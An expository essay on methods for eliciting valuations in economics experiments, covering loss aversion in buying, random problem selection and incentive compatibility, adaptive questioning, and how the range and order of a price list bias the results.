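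Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also describe an experiment by Knetsch in which no money changed hands. Students received either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate and could swap it for the other. In the class that started with the mug, 89% kept it. In the class that started with the chocolate, 10% swapped it for the mug. When students started with neither and chose between them, 56% took the mug. From informal pilots, they also had the impression that the effect was more consistent when people physically held the object. It is probably safest to show participants the product or a picture of it without suggesting that it is already theirs. Im never described the snacks as belonging to the participants in the instructions for the product-or-money list.

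### Whether paying feels like a loss

The small chooser–buyer gap in the first mug experiment suggested that people might not treat spending as a loss. A buyer who gives up $3 may think of it as money she could have had, which economists call a forgone gain. A chooser who takes the mug instead of $3 forgoes the same gain, so the two should switch at the same amount. If the buyer feels the $3 as a loss, and losses count for more than gains, she should switch at a lower amount than the chooser.

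Kahneman later tested this with four economists whose results had conflicted with his. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting hypotheses design and run an experiment together to settle the dispute. *Is there loss aversion in buying*, the resulting working paper, explains that the group wanted to reconcile the 1990 mug results with a 1997 experiment by Bateman, Munro, Rhodes, Starmer and Sugden. Both experiments had rejected the standard theory, in which a person's preferences do not depend on what she starts with, but supported different alternatives.

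The results favored the view that spending feels like a loss. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2005), in *Testing competing models of loss aversion*, call them "broadly consistent" with that hypothesis. Their earlier version (2003) used the same phrase but added that the results did not decisively resolve the question. The evidence is therefore moderate, but it is more convincing because one of the researchers had previously reported little reluctance to buy.

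Karle, Kirchsteiger and Peitz, in *Loss Aversion and Consumption Choice*, offer some support from an experiment in which people chose between two sandwiches. They measured each participant's loss aversion separately. The more loss-averse participants were more likely to take the cheaper sandwich, as long as they did not report too large a difference in taste. One would expect this if paying more felt like a loss, but the participants were also uncertain about the prices, whereas the prices within a row of a price list are known.

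People may feel a loss even over the price of a snack. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, concluded that loss aversion persists when little money is at stake. They used a method that separates loss aversion from other influences on risky choices, such as the way people weight probabilities.

The $10 endowment raises a more serious doubt, because loss aversion does not affect the choices of people who subtract the price from the $10 and consider only what is left. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) found that most participants behaved as if they considered only the net payment when a gamble's outcome was presented as a loss from money they had already been given. If most of Im's participants did the same with the $10, loss aversion cannot explain why so many of them gave lower values when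 buying. But people may do this subtraction more readily in gambles, which involve only money, than in purchases.

Im also cites Chapman and colleagues (2023) and Fehr and Kübler (2022), who found only a low correlation between loss aversion and the endowment effect. If loss aversion caused the whole difference between selling and buying prices, the most loss-averse people should show the largest differences. This is less direct evidence about the gap between the two price lists, because reluctance to sell makes up most of the endowment effect in the mug data. Noisy measures of either one would also weaken the correlation.

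### Explanations other than loss aversion

If loss aversion alone had produced the gap in the snack experiment, a person with the average switch points would weight losses about 1.5 times as heavily as gains (2.87 divided by 1.87). That ratio is plausible. *Exploring the Nature of Loss Aversion* (2006) describes 2 as the much-cited value and considers whether the figure varies between people and attributes.

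The pattern across snacks fits less well. If losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, buying values should be two thirds of product-or-money values for every snack, so the dollar gap should grow with the snack's value. Product-or-money values rose by 29 cents per dollar of shop price, so buying values should have risen by about 19 cents. The rise was an estimated 0.3 cents smaller on the buying list, with a standard error of 2.4 cents, which makes a reduction of 10 cents very unlikely.

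This is only a rough check. It would mislead if the loss-averse participants were also those whose answers hardly followed shop prices. Thoughts of reselling could also have made buyers more sensitive to shop prices and hidden the reduction. Still, the data look more like a fixed reluctance to buy, worth about a dollar, than a percentage markdown.

Inertia could produce a fixed reluctance of this kind. Turning down a purchase meant doing nothing, whereas both options on the product-or-money list gave the person something new. If a purchase has to be worth at least a dollar more than its price before a person buys, she will switch at a price a dollar lower for every snack. *The case against loss aversion*, Collins's review of an article by Gal and Rucker, discusses inertia as a rival explanation of the endowment effect. On a computer screen, though, typing $3 takes no more effort than typing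 $2, so any inertia would have to lie in how people think about buying.

Curved utility is Im's other main candidate explanation. If a person combines the $10 with the price and each further dollar matters more to her than the last, she will be reluctant to give up the top few dollars. A slight curve, with an exponent of about 1.2 in the power utility function, is enough to turn $2.87 into $1.87. But economists usually assume the opposite, that each further dollar matters less. The curve would also make the slope on the buying list about 6 cents flatter, and the data provide evidence against that, though weaker evidence than they provide against simple loss aversion.

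Im also mentions wealth, since participants had an extra $10 only when buying. But people with more money are normally willing to pay more. They also tend to spend a windfall more casually than other money, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler call a "house money effect". Both effects would have raised the buying values, so if they occurred in the snack experiment, the gap would have been even larger for people spending their own money.

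Presentation could matter through any of these channels, because it affects whether people think of the $10 and the price together. Loss aversion is still a reasonable guess for part of the gap, particularly after the adversarial collaboration, but the snack data are not good evidence that it explains the whole gap.

### Using the values to predict other choices

A 35% gap can be a serious problem when the values are an input to another test. Somerville, for example, used values from a buying-type list to test focusing against relative thinking.

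As relative thinking predicts, people bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices. The average participant was willing to pay around 17% more for a product when the set also contained a seemingly irrelevant option. According to Im, Somerville's individual-level estimates of the range parameter γ were negative for 75% of participants, which indicates relative thinking.

The first of these findings does not depend much on the measured values. Raising one of the prices will never make someone who simply adds up dollars buy more, whatever the products are worth to her. The 75% figure depends more on the measured values, because it comes from comparing people's choices with predictions based on them. If a product is worth $10 to someone who adds up dollars, she may still state only $6.50 on the buying list because she misunderstood it. If she later buys the product for $8, the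 other options on offer will seem to have made her overpay.

Whether the gap does any harm here depends on its cause. If the cause is loss aversion, the buying list may actually be the better choice, because the later decisions also involve paying. Let λ be the weight on losses, and let R_q and R_p be the ranges of quality and price in the choice set. For a person who leaves the endowment out of account, a product scores

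q · R_q^γ − λp · (λR_p)^γ

The buying list does not return q but q′ = q/λ, and it shrinks the range of quality in the same proportion, to R′_q = R_q/λ. Putting these into the formula gives

λ^(1+γ) · (q′ · R′_q^γ − p · R_p^γ)

The factor in front is the same positive number for every product, and not buying still scores zero, so the expression in parentheses ranks the options correctly. A model without loss aversion would use the same expression. With product-or-money values, a model without λ would predict that people buy at prices they in fact refuse.

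This works only if people are equally loss averse in both parts of the experiment and treat the endowment the same way in both. It would not correct for misunderstanding of the list, but it qualifies Im's case for using product-or-money values to test models of choice. Those values are the natural input when the later options are combinations of products and cash, but if the later options are purchases, the researcher also has to model how people feel about paying.

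### A follow-up without prices

Im's registered follow-up avoids the difficulty by not mentioning prices in either part. Participants first value 24 snacks, a large and a small pack of each of 12 kinds, on a product-or-money list running from $0.01 to $8. The software then picks four pairs for each person, two with the large and small packs of the same snack and two with different snacks from the same category. The snacks in each pair should have values between $0.10 and $6 that are at least 50 cents apart.

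In the main part, each choice is among the better snack with some cash, the lesser snack with some cash, and either $8 or $10 with no snack. The software calculates the cash amounts from the person's own switch points so that focusing, relative thinking and pairwise normalization predict different patterns of choice. Each person makes 48 of these choices, six for each of the four snack pairs at each of the two no-snack sums.

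An example from the plan shows how an error in the first step could lead to the wrong conclusion. A person values the better snack at $4 and the lesser one at $1. She can have either snack with $3.36, or $8 and no snack. If she adds up dollar values, she takes the $8, because the better snack and its cash come to only $7.36. Both range models also predict that she takes the $8, while pairwise normalization predicts the better snack for values of σ up to 50. But if the better snack is really worth $5 to her, it and its cash come to $8.36. She would then take the snack just by adding up dollar values, and Im would mistake her choice for evidence of pairwise normalization.

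Im registered the follow-up study in March 2024 with 16 choices per person and a target of 80 students. In April, Im raised the number of choices to 48 and lowered the target to 60 students, which simulations suggested would be enough to tell the models apart. That would give 2,880 choices in total. Im planned to finish collecting data by early May 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. They could show which model best predicts choices from product-or-money values, but they won't explain why people switch lower when buying, because the study has no buying list.

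## Paying for one randomly drawn row

Random problem selection is economists' term for paying for one randomly drawn row. Under this rule, someone valuing an ordinary snack has nothing to gain from a false answer. The rule is less reliable if the product is a gamble, and a person can gain by answering falsely if their earlier answers determine later questions.

### Why a false answer never helps

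The argument for random problem selection has four premises:

1. The experimenter fixes the rows in advance, and the person's answers do not affect which row comes up.
2. Every row has some chance of coming up, and she gets what she chose in the row that does.
3. Her preference between the two options in a row does not depend on the other rows.
4. Replacing a possible prize with one she prefers, and changing nothing else, never makes a gamble worse for her. This is statewise monotonicity.

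In the earlier example, a snack is worth $4.20 to a person, and the list has sixteen rows from $0.50 to $8.00. The table shows what she gets if she answers truthfully, if she claims the snack is worth $6, and if she claims it is worth $3.

| Row drawn | Truthful | Claims $6 | Claims $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 or less | Snack | Snack | Snack |
| $3.50 | Snack | Snack | $3.50 (loses $0.70) |
| $4.00 | Snack | Snack | $4.00 (loses $0.20) |
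| $4.50 | $4.50 | Snack (loses $0.30) | $4.50 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | Snack (loses $0.80) | $5.00 |
| $5.50 | $5.50 | Snack (loses $1.30) | $5.50 |
| $6.00 | $6.00 | Snack (loses $1.80) | $6.00 |
| $6.50 or more | The cash | The cash | The cash |

Both false claims give her a prize she likes less in some rows and a better prize in none, so by the fourth premise neither can improve the whole gamble.

The argument holds even if the experimenter draws some rows more often than others or the person has strange beliefs about which row will come up, as long as she thinks each row could be drawn. It also holds whether she is cautious or enjoys risk.

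The rule elicits a person's true choice in each row, which is not necessarily her quality value. A loss-averse buyer's truthful answers on a buy-or-keep list still give too low a value for q.

### Why not pay for every row

Paying for every row can distort people's answers, even if it gives them a stronger reason to take each choice seriously. On the sixteen-row list, a person who answered truthfully would get eight snacks and $50 in cash, and she probably doesn't want eight snacks. Suppose the first is worth $4.20 to her and each further one only 80 cents. She would do best to take the snack in the $0.50 row and the cash in all the others. Her choices would then imply that the snack is worth between $0.50 and $1.00 to her.

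Other goods are worth more together than apart. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2020), in *Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries*, use the example of a pair of shoes. One question offers an apple or a left shoe, and another offers a banana or a right shoe. Someone who would choose the fruit in either question alone may choose both shoes if she keeps both prizes. If the experimenter pays for only one question, the same answers leave her with a single shoe. Similarly, two gambles that look unattractive separately may together form a fairly safe portfolio.

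Earnings can also influence later answers. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, describe an auction experiment in which Ham and colleagues gave bidders randomly chosen extra payments. How much money bidders had accumulated affected their bids.

Paying for every question works under a different assumption, which Healy, Azrieli and Chambers (2016), in *Incentives in Experiments*, call "no complementarities at the top". It means that if a person takes her favorite option from each question, she ends up with the best bundle she could have put together. This is plausible for a few small sums of money, but not for snacks or shoes. It is also implausible when an experimenter pays for one row from each of 30 snack lists, because the participant might go home with a dozen snacks. Im's procedure avoids this problem by drawing a single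 row from all the lists combined.

### The theorem

A payment rule is incentive compatible if no false answer gives a person a better result than the true one. In *Incentives in Experiments* (2018), Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove that random problem selection is essentially the only such rule if one assumes only monotonicity.

This is because monotonicity rarely determines which of two gambles a person prefers when each is better in some outcomes of the random draw. To guarantee truthful answers from everyone, a rule must therefore make the truth at least as good as any lie in each outcome. So in each outcome, a truthful person must get her favorite of all the prizes she could have gotten with any set of answers. The experimenter can arrange this only if the person's answers reveal which of those prizes she likes best. Usually they reveal this only if the prizes are the options in one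 of the questions, and giving her the favorite then means paying for that question.

The word "essentially" allows for some exceptions. If a person has compared three snacks in pairs, her answers also reveal her favorite of the three, and the experimenter could safely give her that one. A fixed payment, such as a show-up fee, is harmless too, since her answers do not affect it.

The theorem assumes that people have definite preferences and make no mistakes. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy note that if people choose partly at random, even the definition of incentive compatibility becomes unclear.

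Their 2020 paper considers experiments that use dice or coins and whose participants accept the odds as objective, which lets one assume more about how people choose. Someone who accepts that two rows are equally likely should not care which gives her the snack and which gives her the cash. More generally, she should not choose a gamble if another one gives her a better chance of getting something at least as good, whatever standard of "good" one picks. This assumption rules out more false answers, so more payment rules may be incentive compatible. But the additional rules are not widely applicable, and random problem selection remains the only one that works across a broad range of experiments. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy also suspect that some of the alternatives would confuse participants.

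A researcher may want to learn only part of a person's ranking, such as which products the person would accept. *Coarse Preference Elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019) shows that, without objective probabilities, a researcher can elicit a fact about the ranking only if she could also elicit it by offering several menus and paying for one randomly chosen answer.

*Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) applies this to shortlists of products. A product is acceptable if the person prefers it to some outside option, such as buying nothing. Under a few natural conditions, a researcher can truthfully elicit only two unranked shortlists without learning anything more: the person's single favorite, if it is acceptable, or all the acceptable products. To elicit all the acceptable products, the researcher asks the person to choose between each product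 and the outside option, and pays for one of those choices. Under the same conditions, no method elicits just the three best acceptable products out of ten. A researcher who wants that list has to ask for more information, such as a full ranking, and derive the list from it.

### When the fourth premise fails

Economists began to doubt these payment rules because of a puzzle called preference reversal. In experiments from the 1970s, many people put a higher price on one lottery but chose the other when they compared the two directly. Holt (1986) and Karni and Safra (1987) pointed out that the payment procedure could produce this pattern by itself if people do not maximize expected utility.

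In a small example, a lottery L pays $3 or nothing with equal chance. In the first row of a list, a person chooses between L and $1, and in the second row between L and $2. A coin toss then decides which row's choice the person receives.

Suppose she follows rank-dependent utility, a model in which people distort probabilities. She multiplies each step up in prize money by a weight w(p), where p is her chance of getting at least the higher amount. Her weights are w(0.25) = 0.15, w(0.5) = 0.35, w(0.75) = 0.55 and w(1) = 1. L gives her a 50% chance of $3, so it is worth $3 × 0.35 = $1.05 to her. If she faced only one of the choices, she would take L over $1 but would take $2 over L.

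The list gives her four possible combinations of answers:

| First row | Second row | Possible prizes | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | $2 (both truthful) | $3 (25%), $2 (50%), $0 (25%) | 2 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 = 1.25 |
| $1 | $2 | $2 (50%), $1 (50%) | 1 + 1 × 0.35 = 1.35 |
| L | L | $3 (50%), $0 (50%) | 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 |
| $1 | L | $3 (25%), $1 (50%), $0 (25%) | 1 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.85 |

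Her best combination includes a lie in the first row, where she takes $1 although she prefers L. The lie removes any chance of getting nothing, an outcome she is especially averse to because of her weights.

Monotonicity is the premise that fails, because she prefers L to $1, yet replacing $1 with L reduces the worth of the whole gamble from 1.35 to 1.25. This happens only if she both distorts probabilities and does what economists call reducing compound lotteries, which means multiplying the chances of the coin toss by those of the lottery and evaluating everything as a single gamble. If she instead first worked out that L is worth 1.05 and only then considered the coin toss, telling the truth would be worth 1.05 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 1.38, and she would have no reason to lie.

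This is why Healy, in the instructions discussed earlier, says that price lists do not require people to maximize expected utility unless they reduce compound lotteries in this way. Someone who reduces compound lotteries and satisfies monotonicity must have expected utility preferences.

#### What this means for a snack

An ordinary snack is not a lottery, so a row contains no probabilities to multiply by the chance that the row is drawn. If we replace L with a snack that is definitely worth $1.05 to her, truthful answers are worth 1.38 and the lie is still worth 1.35, even if she treats the whole list as one gamble. Truthful answers are also better in longer lists. When all the prizes are certain, truthful answers give her at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of satisfaction as false ones do, and people with rank-dependent utility always prefer such a gamble.

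The problem returns if she doesn't know what the product is worth to her. A snack she has never tasted, equally likely to be worth $3 or nothing to her, is just like L, so on the two-row list she would take $1 instead. The same could happen with an unfamiliar wine or a used phone that may not last. Letting people taste or inspect the product before they fill in the list should reduce this risk.

Monotonicity is an assumption about people that may fail even with a familiar snack. Someone who has chosen the snack in most rows may start looking forward to it and be disappointed if she gets cash instead. If she anticipates that disappointment, her choice in one row can depend on how many other rows would give her the snack.

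Another exception is people who dislike unknown odds. *Empirical Tests of Incentive Compatibility* (Healy, 2026) describes two urns of red and blue balls, one with known proportions and one with unknown proportions. One question offers a choice between a bet that pays $2.00 if a red ball is drawn from the known urn and a bet that pays $2.10 if a red ball is drawn from the unknown urn. A second question offers the same bets on blue. A person might prefer the known urn in each question alone. But if a coin toss decides which question counts, she can hedge by choosing the unknown urn in both, which gives her an even chance of $2.10 whatever color is drawn. An umbrella and a sun hat for tomorrow are similarly related, because each is valuable in the weather that makes the other useless. Healy concludes that random problem selection is not incentive compatible in such cases, but doubts whether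 the behavior seen in experiments is hedging.

### Tests with lotteries

Whether this matters in practice depends on whether people think about their choices together. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020), participants made sets of connected choices about investments, sharing money and shopping. Between 40% and 43% of participants made choices consistent with considering each choice separately, and at most 15% made choices consistent with considering them all together. After an adjustment for how precise each model's predictions are, the model in which people consider each choice separately best described 74% of participants.

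Early tests of random payment were also mostly reassuring. Healy's review includes an experiment by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) with 202 participants and 20 questions. Some participants knew that only the first question would count, others that only the second would, and others that the experimenter would draw one of the 20. The payment rule did not significantly change answers to the first question (p = 0.685) or the second (p = 0.120). An earlier study by Starmer and Sugden, with 40 people per group, had more mixed results. Healy calculates p-values of 0.356 and 0.043 for its two comparisons.

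These studies asked separate questions, whereas a price list places many similar choices next to each other, which may encourage people to treat them as one decision about where to switch. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019), in *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*, found that online workers chose a lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list.

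The experiment had 571 participants. Some chose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, either as their only choice or with one other choice on a separate screen. Others saw the same choice as row 11 of a 26-row list, in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50%. Outside the list, 23% of people chose the lottery, compared with 45% in the list. A second comparison halved all the chances, so that people chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. Outside the list, 30% chose the 40% chance of $4, compared with 38% in the list, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

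Freeman and colleagues explain this by the special appeal of certainty. A person who makes one choice can guarantee herself $3. On a list, she will usually take the lottery in the first few rows, where it is very likely to pay, so she already has some chance of getting nothing. Taking the $3 in row 11 no longer guarantees her anything, so the lottery becomes more attractive by comparison. In the second comparison, neither option was certain even in a single choice, so using a list did not remove any certainty.

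However, the experiment cannot show that random payment was responsible, because the list changed both what people saw and how the experimenters paid them. Drichoutis and colleagues mention a later experiment by Freeman and Mayraz, in which people still took more risks on a list when they knew in advance which row would count. This suggests that at least part of the effect comes from seeing the rows together.

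A cleaner test shows everyone the same rows and varies only the payment. *Separated decisions* (Brown and Healy, 2018) did this with a list of 20 rows about lotteries and 60 to 63 students in each group. Some groups were paid for one randomly drawn row, and others knew they would be paid only for row 14. When all the rows were on one screen, random payment made students switch significantly later, which is evidence that random payment was not incentive compatible. When each row had its own screen and the rows appeared in random order, the payment rule made no significant difference.

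Another group saw row 14 alone. Compared with this group, students who saw the whole list but knew that only row 14 counted tended to switch earlier, closer to the middle, though this effect was not quite significant. It nearly canceled out the opposite effect of random payment, so a researcher who compared only the ordinary list with the single choice would have found little wrong with the list. Healy does not expect the two effects to cancel out in general.

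Separate screens also produced more inconsistent answers, with people switching back and forth between the columns. Brown and Healy argue that since the separated version was incentive compatible, the inconsistencies must be part of people's preferences, which the ordinary list makes look more orderly than they are. That seems too strong, because people with no reason to lie can still be careless, especially after 20 similar screens in random order. Brown and Healy first ran the separated version on paper, but participants did not take it seriously, so the researchers moved it to computers that required an answer to every row. Eckel and colleagues, who had used scrambled lists with poor working people, came to think scrambling was a bad idea because it made answers more inconsistent and variable.

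The tests used lotteries, where random payment can in theory distort answers. They give little reason to expect the same distortion when people price a familiar product such as a snack, though seeing the whole list could still pull people toward the middle. A single list or a typed switch point is therefore a reasonable choice for such products. When a product's worth is very uncertain, showing the choices on separate screens is worth considering. Freeman and colleagues recommend adding a control group that makes only one of the choices, so that a researcher can check the list directly.

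### Tests with a known value

Researchers cannot check whether a person's answer about a real product is true. Drichoutis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a card that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, either $1 or $3. Each of 2,575 online participants named the lowest price at which they would sell the card back, and the right answer was always the card's stated value. They did this six times under different conditions. The computer then drew an offer at random.

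The experimenters compared five payment rules. Under one, a single randomly drawn task counted toward payment. Under the other four, all six tasks counted, with either one draw or separate draws for the offers, and the total was either paid in full or divided by six. They also varied the chance that a participant's decisions would earn any money: 100%, 50%, 1%, 0.2% or zero.

Neither factor had a significant effect. On average, answers were off by 52% of the card's value, and the average error was between 49% and 55% under each of the five payment rules. Only 15.5% of answers were exactly right. In a second experiment, 637 people sold cards in an auction instead. They made fewer errors, but payment again had no effect.

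Drichoutis and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry less about incentive compatibility and more about how they present the choices. The advice about presentation is well supported, since so many people got a simple question wrong, but these two experiments are not enough to support worrying less about incentive compatibility. Cards worth a few dollars are neither complements nor substitutes, so the theory gives little reason to expect problems from paying for all six. The payment rule might have mattered if participants had been valuing goods that can be, such as snacks or shoes.

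The result for hypothetical payment has a similar limit. People had no motive to misstate the value of a card with a number on it, but they tend to overstate what they would pay for consumer goods. Payment did have an effect in a third experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues, which used lotteries. When no option was certain, people made safer choices if every decision counted toward their payment.

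Researchers on a budget may not need to pay every participant. Ahles and colleagues (2024) found that paying only 10% or even 1% of participants produced values statistically indistinguishable from those of people who were certain to be paid, while purely hypothetical values were higher.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Stopping a list once the answer is clear makes it less tedious, but *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows that it also rewards people for overstating how much the snack is worth to them. For example, a computer might offer the snack against $0.50, then $1.00 and so on, stop as soon as the person takes the cash, and give them what they chose in one randomly drawn question from those it asked.

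They use a lottery as their example, but the $4.20 snack works in the same way. A truthful person takes the snack eight times and then takes $4.50, so she has one chance in nine of getting the $4.50 and otherwise gets the snack. If she pretends to prefer the snack at $4.50 as well, she gets to see the $5.00 row. These are her average results, counting the snack as $4.20:

| She first takes the cash at | Questions asked | Average result |
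|---|---|---|
| $4.50 (truthful) | 9 | $4.23 |
| $5.00 | 10 | $4.28 |
| $6.00 | 12 | $4.35 |
| $8.00 | 16 | $4.44 |

On a complete list, taking the snack in the $4.50 row costs her 30 cents if that row is drawn. Here it costs her much less, because refusing the $4.50 also brings her better offers. Her answers now determine which rows exist, so the first premise of the dominance argument fails.

Searching by halves is faster but has the same flaw. Suppose the possible amounts are $1 to $7 and a snack is worth $3 to someone. The computer first offers her $4 instead of the snack. If she answers truthfully, she accepts $4, refuses $2, and is finally offered $3, which is as good to her as the snack. Her three possible prizes are worth $4, $3 and $3, or $3.33 on average. If she acts as though the snack were worth $5, she refuses $4 and then accepts $6 and $5, which raises her average to $4.67.

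Echenique and Prasad's first remedy is to accept that people will overstate and to calculate their true values from the overstated ones. This works only if people with different values stop at different points, which they don't in the step-by-step list above. Someone who values the snack at $2 also does best on average by holding out for $8, so her answers would match those of the person who values it at $4.20.

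The experimenter can separate them by making the final question less likely to count the longer the list goes on. Suppose the chance halves with each further question, and the person gets the snack if the final question doesn't count. Anyone who goes by average results will then stop exactly one row too late, and the experimenter can subtract that row. But if the final question is certain to count when the list ends at the first question, it has only a 1 in 256 chance of counting when the list ends at the ninth, so the gain from choosing the best stopping point is a fraction of a cent.

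The condition in Echenique and Prasad's proof is even stricter. On a sixteen-row list, for someone who adds up dollars, the chance must fall more than 32-fold with each question, so by the seventh question it is below one in a billion. The correction also assumes that everyone works out the best lie, so it would push the values of honest participants too low.

Echenique and Prasad also show that the search by halves can use this payment scheme, which depends only on where the search ends. Simply carrying out the person's last choice is not enough, because the person with the $3 snack could refuse $4 and $6 and walk away with $7. In the more general part of their paper, they do carry out the last choice, but they design the sequence of questions so that a person gains at most a negligible amount by steering it.

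An easier solution for a price list is to ask fewer questions while keeping every row in the draw. Once the person takes $4.50, the computer fills in the cash for all the higher amounts and draws from all sixteen rows. Holding out for $8.00 would then give her the snack in rows where she prefers the money, so the dominance argument applies again. Freeman and colleagues used a version of this in some of their groups. A few unpaid questions narrowed down the switch point, the computer filled in the list, and participants could change any row before the draw. Of these participants, 96% switched only once, compared with 85% of those who filled in the list themselves. However, this version did not remove the extra risk-taking on lists.

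#### Values that set later choices

A similar problem arises when an experimenter uses a person's switch point to construct later questions. Suppose that after the sixteen-row list, the person who values the snack at $4.20 faces one more choice, between the snack and a sum $1 higher than the highest amount she turned down. The sum is $5 if she answered the list truthfully and $7 if she claimed that the snack was worth $6. If there is an even chance that the later question counts, lying gains her an average of $1.00 on that question and costs her an average of only 13 cents on the list.

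Im's follow-up study is open to this kind of manipulation in principle, because it calculates cash amounts from each person's switch points. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) compares how people choose for themselves and for others. Its experiment is also open to manipulation in principle, because the amounts in some of its 20 price lists depended on earlier switch points.

Agranov and colleagues think that manipulation was unlikely. Participants would have had trouble noticing the link between the questions, because the order varied and the formulas disguised it. The measured risk and time preferences also looked like those in other studies, and the researchers cite two experiments with adaptive questions that found little evidence of gaming. These are good reasons to think that few people gamed the lists, but the first relies on participants not understanding the design,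 so a researcher who explains every step to them can't use it.

Agranov and colleagues also describe a procedure by Johnson and colleagues (2021) that removes the incentive. The experimenter defines the full set of possible questions in advance and asks each person only some of them. At the end, the experimenter draws one question from the full set. If the person has already answered it, her answer counts, and if she hasn't, she answers it then.

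In the example above, the full set would include the sixteen rows of the list and sixteen possible later questions, with cash amounts from $1.50 to $9.00. Claiming that the snack is worth $6 would still change which later question she sees first, but it would no longer make the $7 question more likely to count. The drawback is that she has not yet answered most of the later questions in the draw. The answer the researcher wanted from her counts only one time in 32, which gives her less reason to think about it carefully.

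## Setting the prices and estimating the value

Random payment gives people a reason to answer truthfully in every row, but the researcher still has to decide which amounts to offer, in what order, and how people mark their answers. These decisions can change the result a good deal. In a South African experiment, the same ten rows gave a positive average value in one order and a slightly negative one in the reverse order. Researchers can detect some of these problems in the data, and a statistical model can correct part of the resulting error.

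### The lowest and highest amounts

A list can locate only values within its range. If someone takes the snack in all sixteen rows of the earlier list, the researcher learns that the snack is worth at least $8.00 to that person, but not how much more. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* (Jack, McDermott and Sautmann, 2022) surveys studies that used price lists. In the studies that reported how many people never switched, the share ranged from 1–2% to 74%.

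Never switching can be a sensible answer. Diekert, Eymess and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Unit Willingness to Pay Elicitation in the Field*, point out that people may refuse a product at every price because they have enough of it already, prefer another one or are short of cash. But on a Tanzanian list that Jack and colleagues mention, people could buy ordinary tomatoes for up to 1,000 shillings when the market price was 300 to 400, so anyone who said yes in every row had probably stopped reading the prices.

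A researcher can tell strong preferences from mistakes by adding a list with a known answer, similar to the cards that Drichoutis and colleagues used. Jack and colleagues describe a Ugandan list on which people could buy a card at prices from 0 to 2,000 shillings and redeem it for 1,400. Everyone should have bought the card at prices below 1,400 and refused it at prices above, so a person who never switched had made an error.

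A wide range reduces the number of people who never switch, but the range itself can influence the answers. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept for sharing personal data, such as their posts or their list of friends. Some participants saw lists from $0 to $50, and others saw lists from $50 to $100. After each list, they typed an exact amount, which could lie outside the range. Both groups knew the computer would draw its offer from between $0 and $95, so they had the same incentives and differed only in the rows they saw. They had also practiced giving answers outside the range. For a $60 gift card, for example, people with the low list had to refuse every row and then type $60.

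The low list still reduced the average by about $16, with all answers above $100 counted as $100. (The paper also reports a fall of 53%, but this is a coefficient on logged values, which converts to a fall of about 41%.) The amounts people typed bunched at the ends of the range they had seen. Oddly, the low list also made more people refuse to share their data at any price (21.2% of answers, compared with 15.5% for the high list). Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that the low offers provoked a backlash, or that people whose values were far above the top row did not bother to work out a figure.

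Personal data may be an extreme case, since few people have ever sold any. *Valuation Using Multiple Price Lists Format* is more reassuring because it found that product values were robust to framing, and Jack and colleagues cite it as a model for testing the range and the number of rows. If many answers fall at the first and last amounts, a researcher should still suspect that the range is affecting them, and can check directly by giving part of the sample a different range.

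The same check reveals whether people are drawn to the middle of the list. On the sixteen-row snack list, someone who values the snack at $4.20 switches between $4.00 and $4.50. That is also the middle of the list, so someone who paid no attention and switched halfway down would give the same answer. If the list ran to $12.00 in the same steps, the inattentive person would switch between $6.00 and $6.50, while the attentive person would still switch between $4.00 and $4.50.

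### The size of the steps

Small price steps matter a lot for measuring one person's value but little for measuring an average. Suppose that values vary between people with a standard deviation of $1, and that the researcher records the midpoint of each person's interval. With 50-cent steps, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 14 cents (the step width divided by √12). For 100 people, this raises the standard error of the average from 10.0 cents to 10.1 cents. Even $2 steps would raise it only to about 11.5 cents. Recruiting more people will therefore usually make the average more precise than adding rows would.

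The steps need not be equal. Jack and colleagues recommend making them smaller around the values that matter for the research question and calibrating them in a pilot. Their list compared an electricity voucher with cash. They wanted to know whether people preferred one to the other, so they put most rows near a difference of zero. The two amounts differed by 1, 3, 8, 20 and 40 rand in each direction.

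This range was probably too narrow for the participants. According to the fitted model (explained later in this section), about a third of them had values beyond the 40-rand limits. About 30% never switched, and adding more rows near zero could not have located their values.

### Which end comes first

People tend to stay with the option that looks better at the start. In the South African experiment, 506 people used a tablet to choose between the voucher and cash, one row at a time. The software randomly started them with either the rows that favored the voucher (100 rand of electricity or 60 rand in cash) or those that favored cash.

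People who began with the voucher rows valued the voucher at 8.9 rand more than the same amount of cash. Those who began with the cash rows valued it at 2.4 rand less, a difference that was not statistically significant. A researcher who used only the first order would have concluded that people would give up nearly 10% of a 100-rand transfer to receive it as electricity.

The order also affected people who never switched, whose answers look like strong preferences. Of those who began with the voucher rows, 63% took the voucher every time, compared with 45% of those who began with the cash rows. Whether the voucher appeared on the left or the right of the screen made little difference, with an estimated effect of 0.4 rand and a standard error of 0.65.

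For a snack list, this suggests that values will be too high if the cash amounts rise from row to row, because the first rows favor the snack, and too low if the amounts fall. The simplest protection is to give each order to half the participants and compare the results. Of the 23 studies that Jack and colleagues list, only three varied the order of the rows.

Averaging the two groups removes the bias only if the pull is equally strong in both directions. Jack and colleagues found some sign that it was stronger toward cash, though their data also allow another interpretation. Not everyone is susceptible. They cite a study by Channa and colleagues on grain quality checks, which found a strong order effect among farmers but none among traders.

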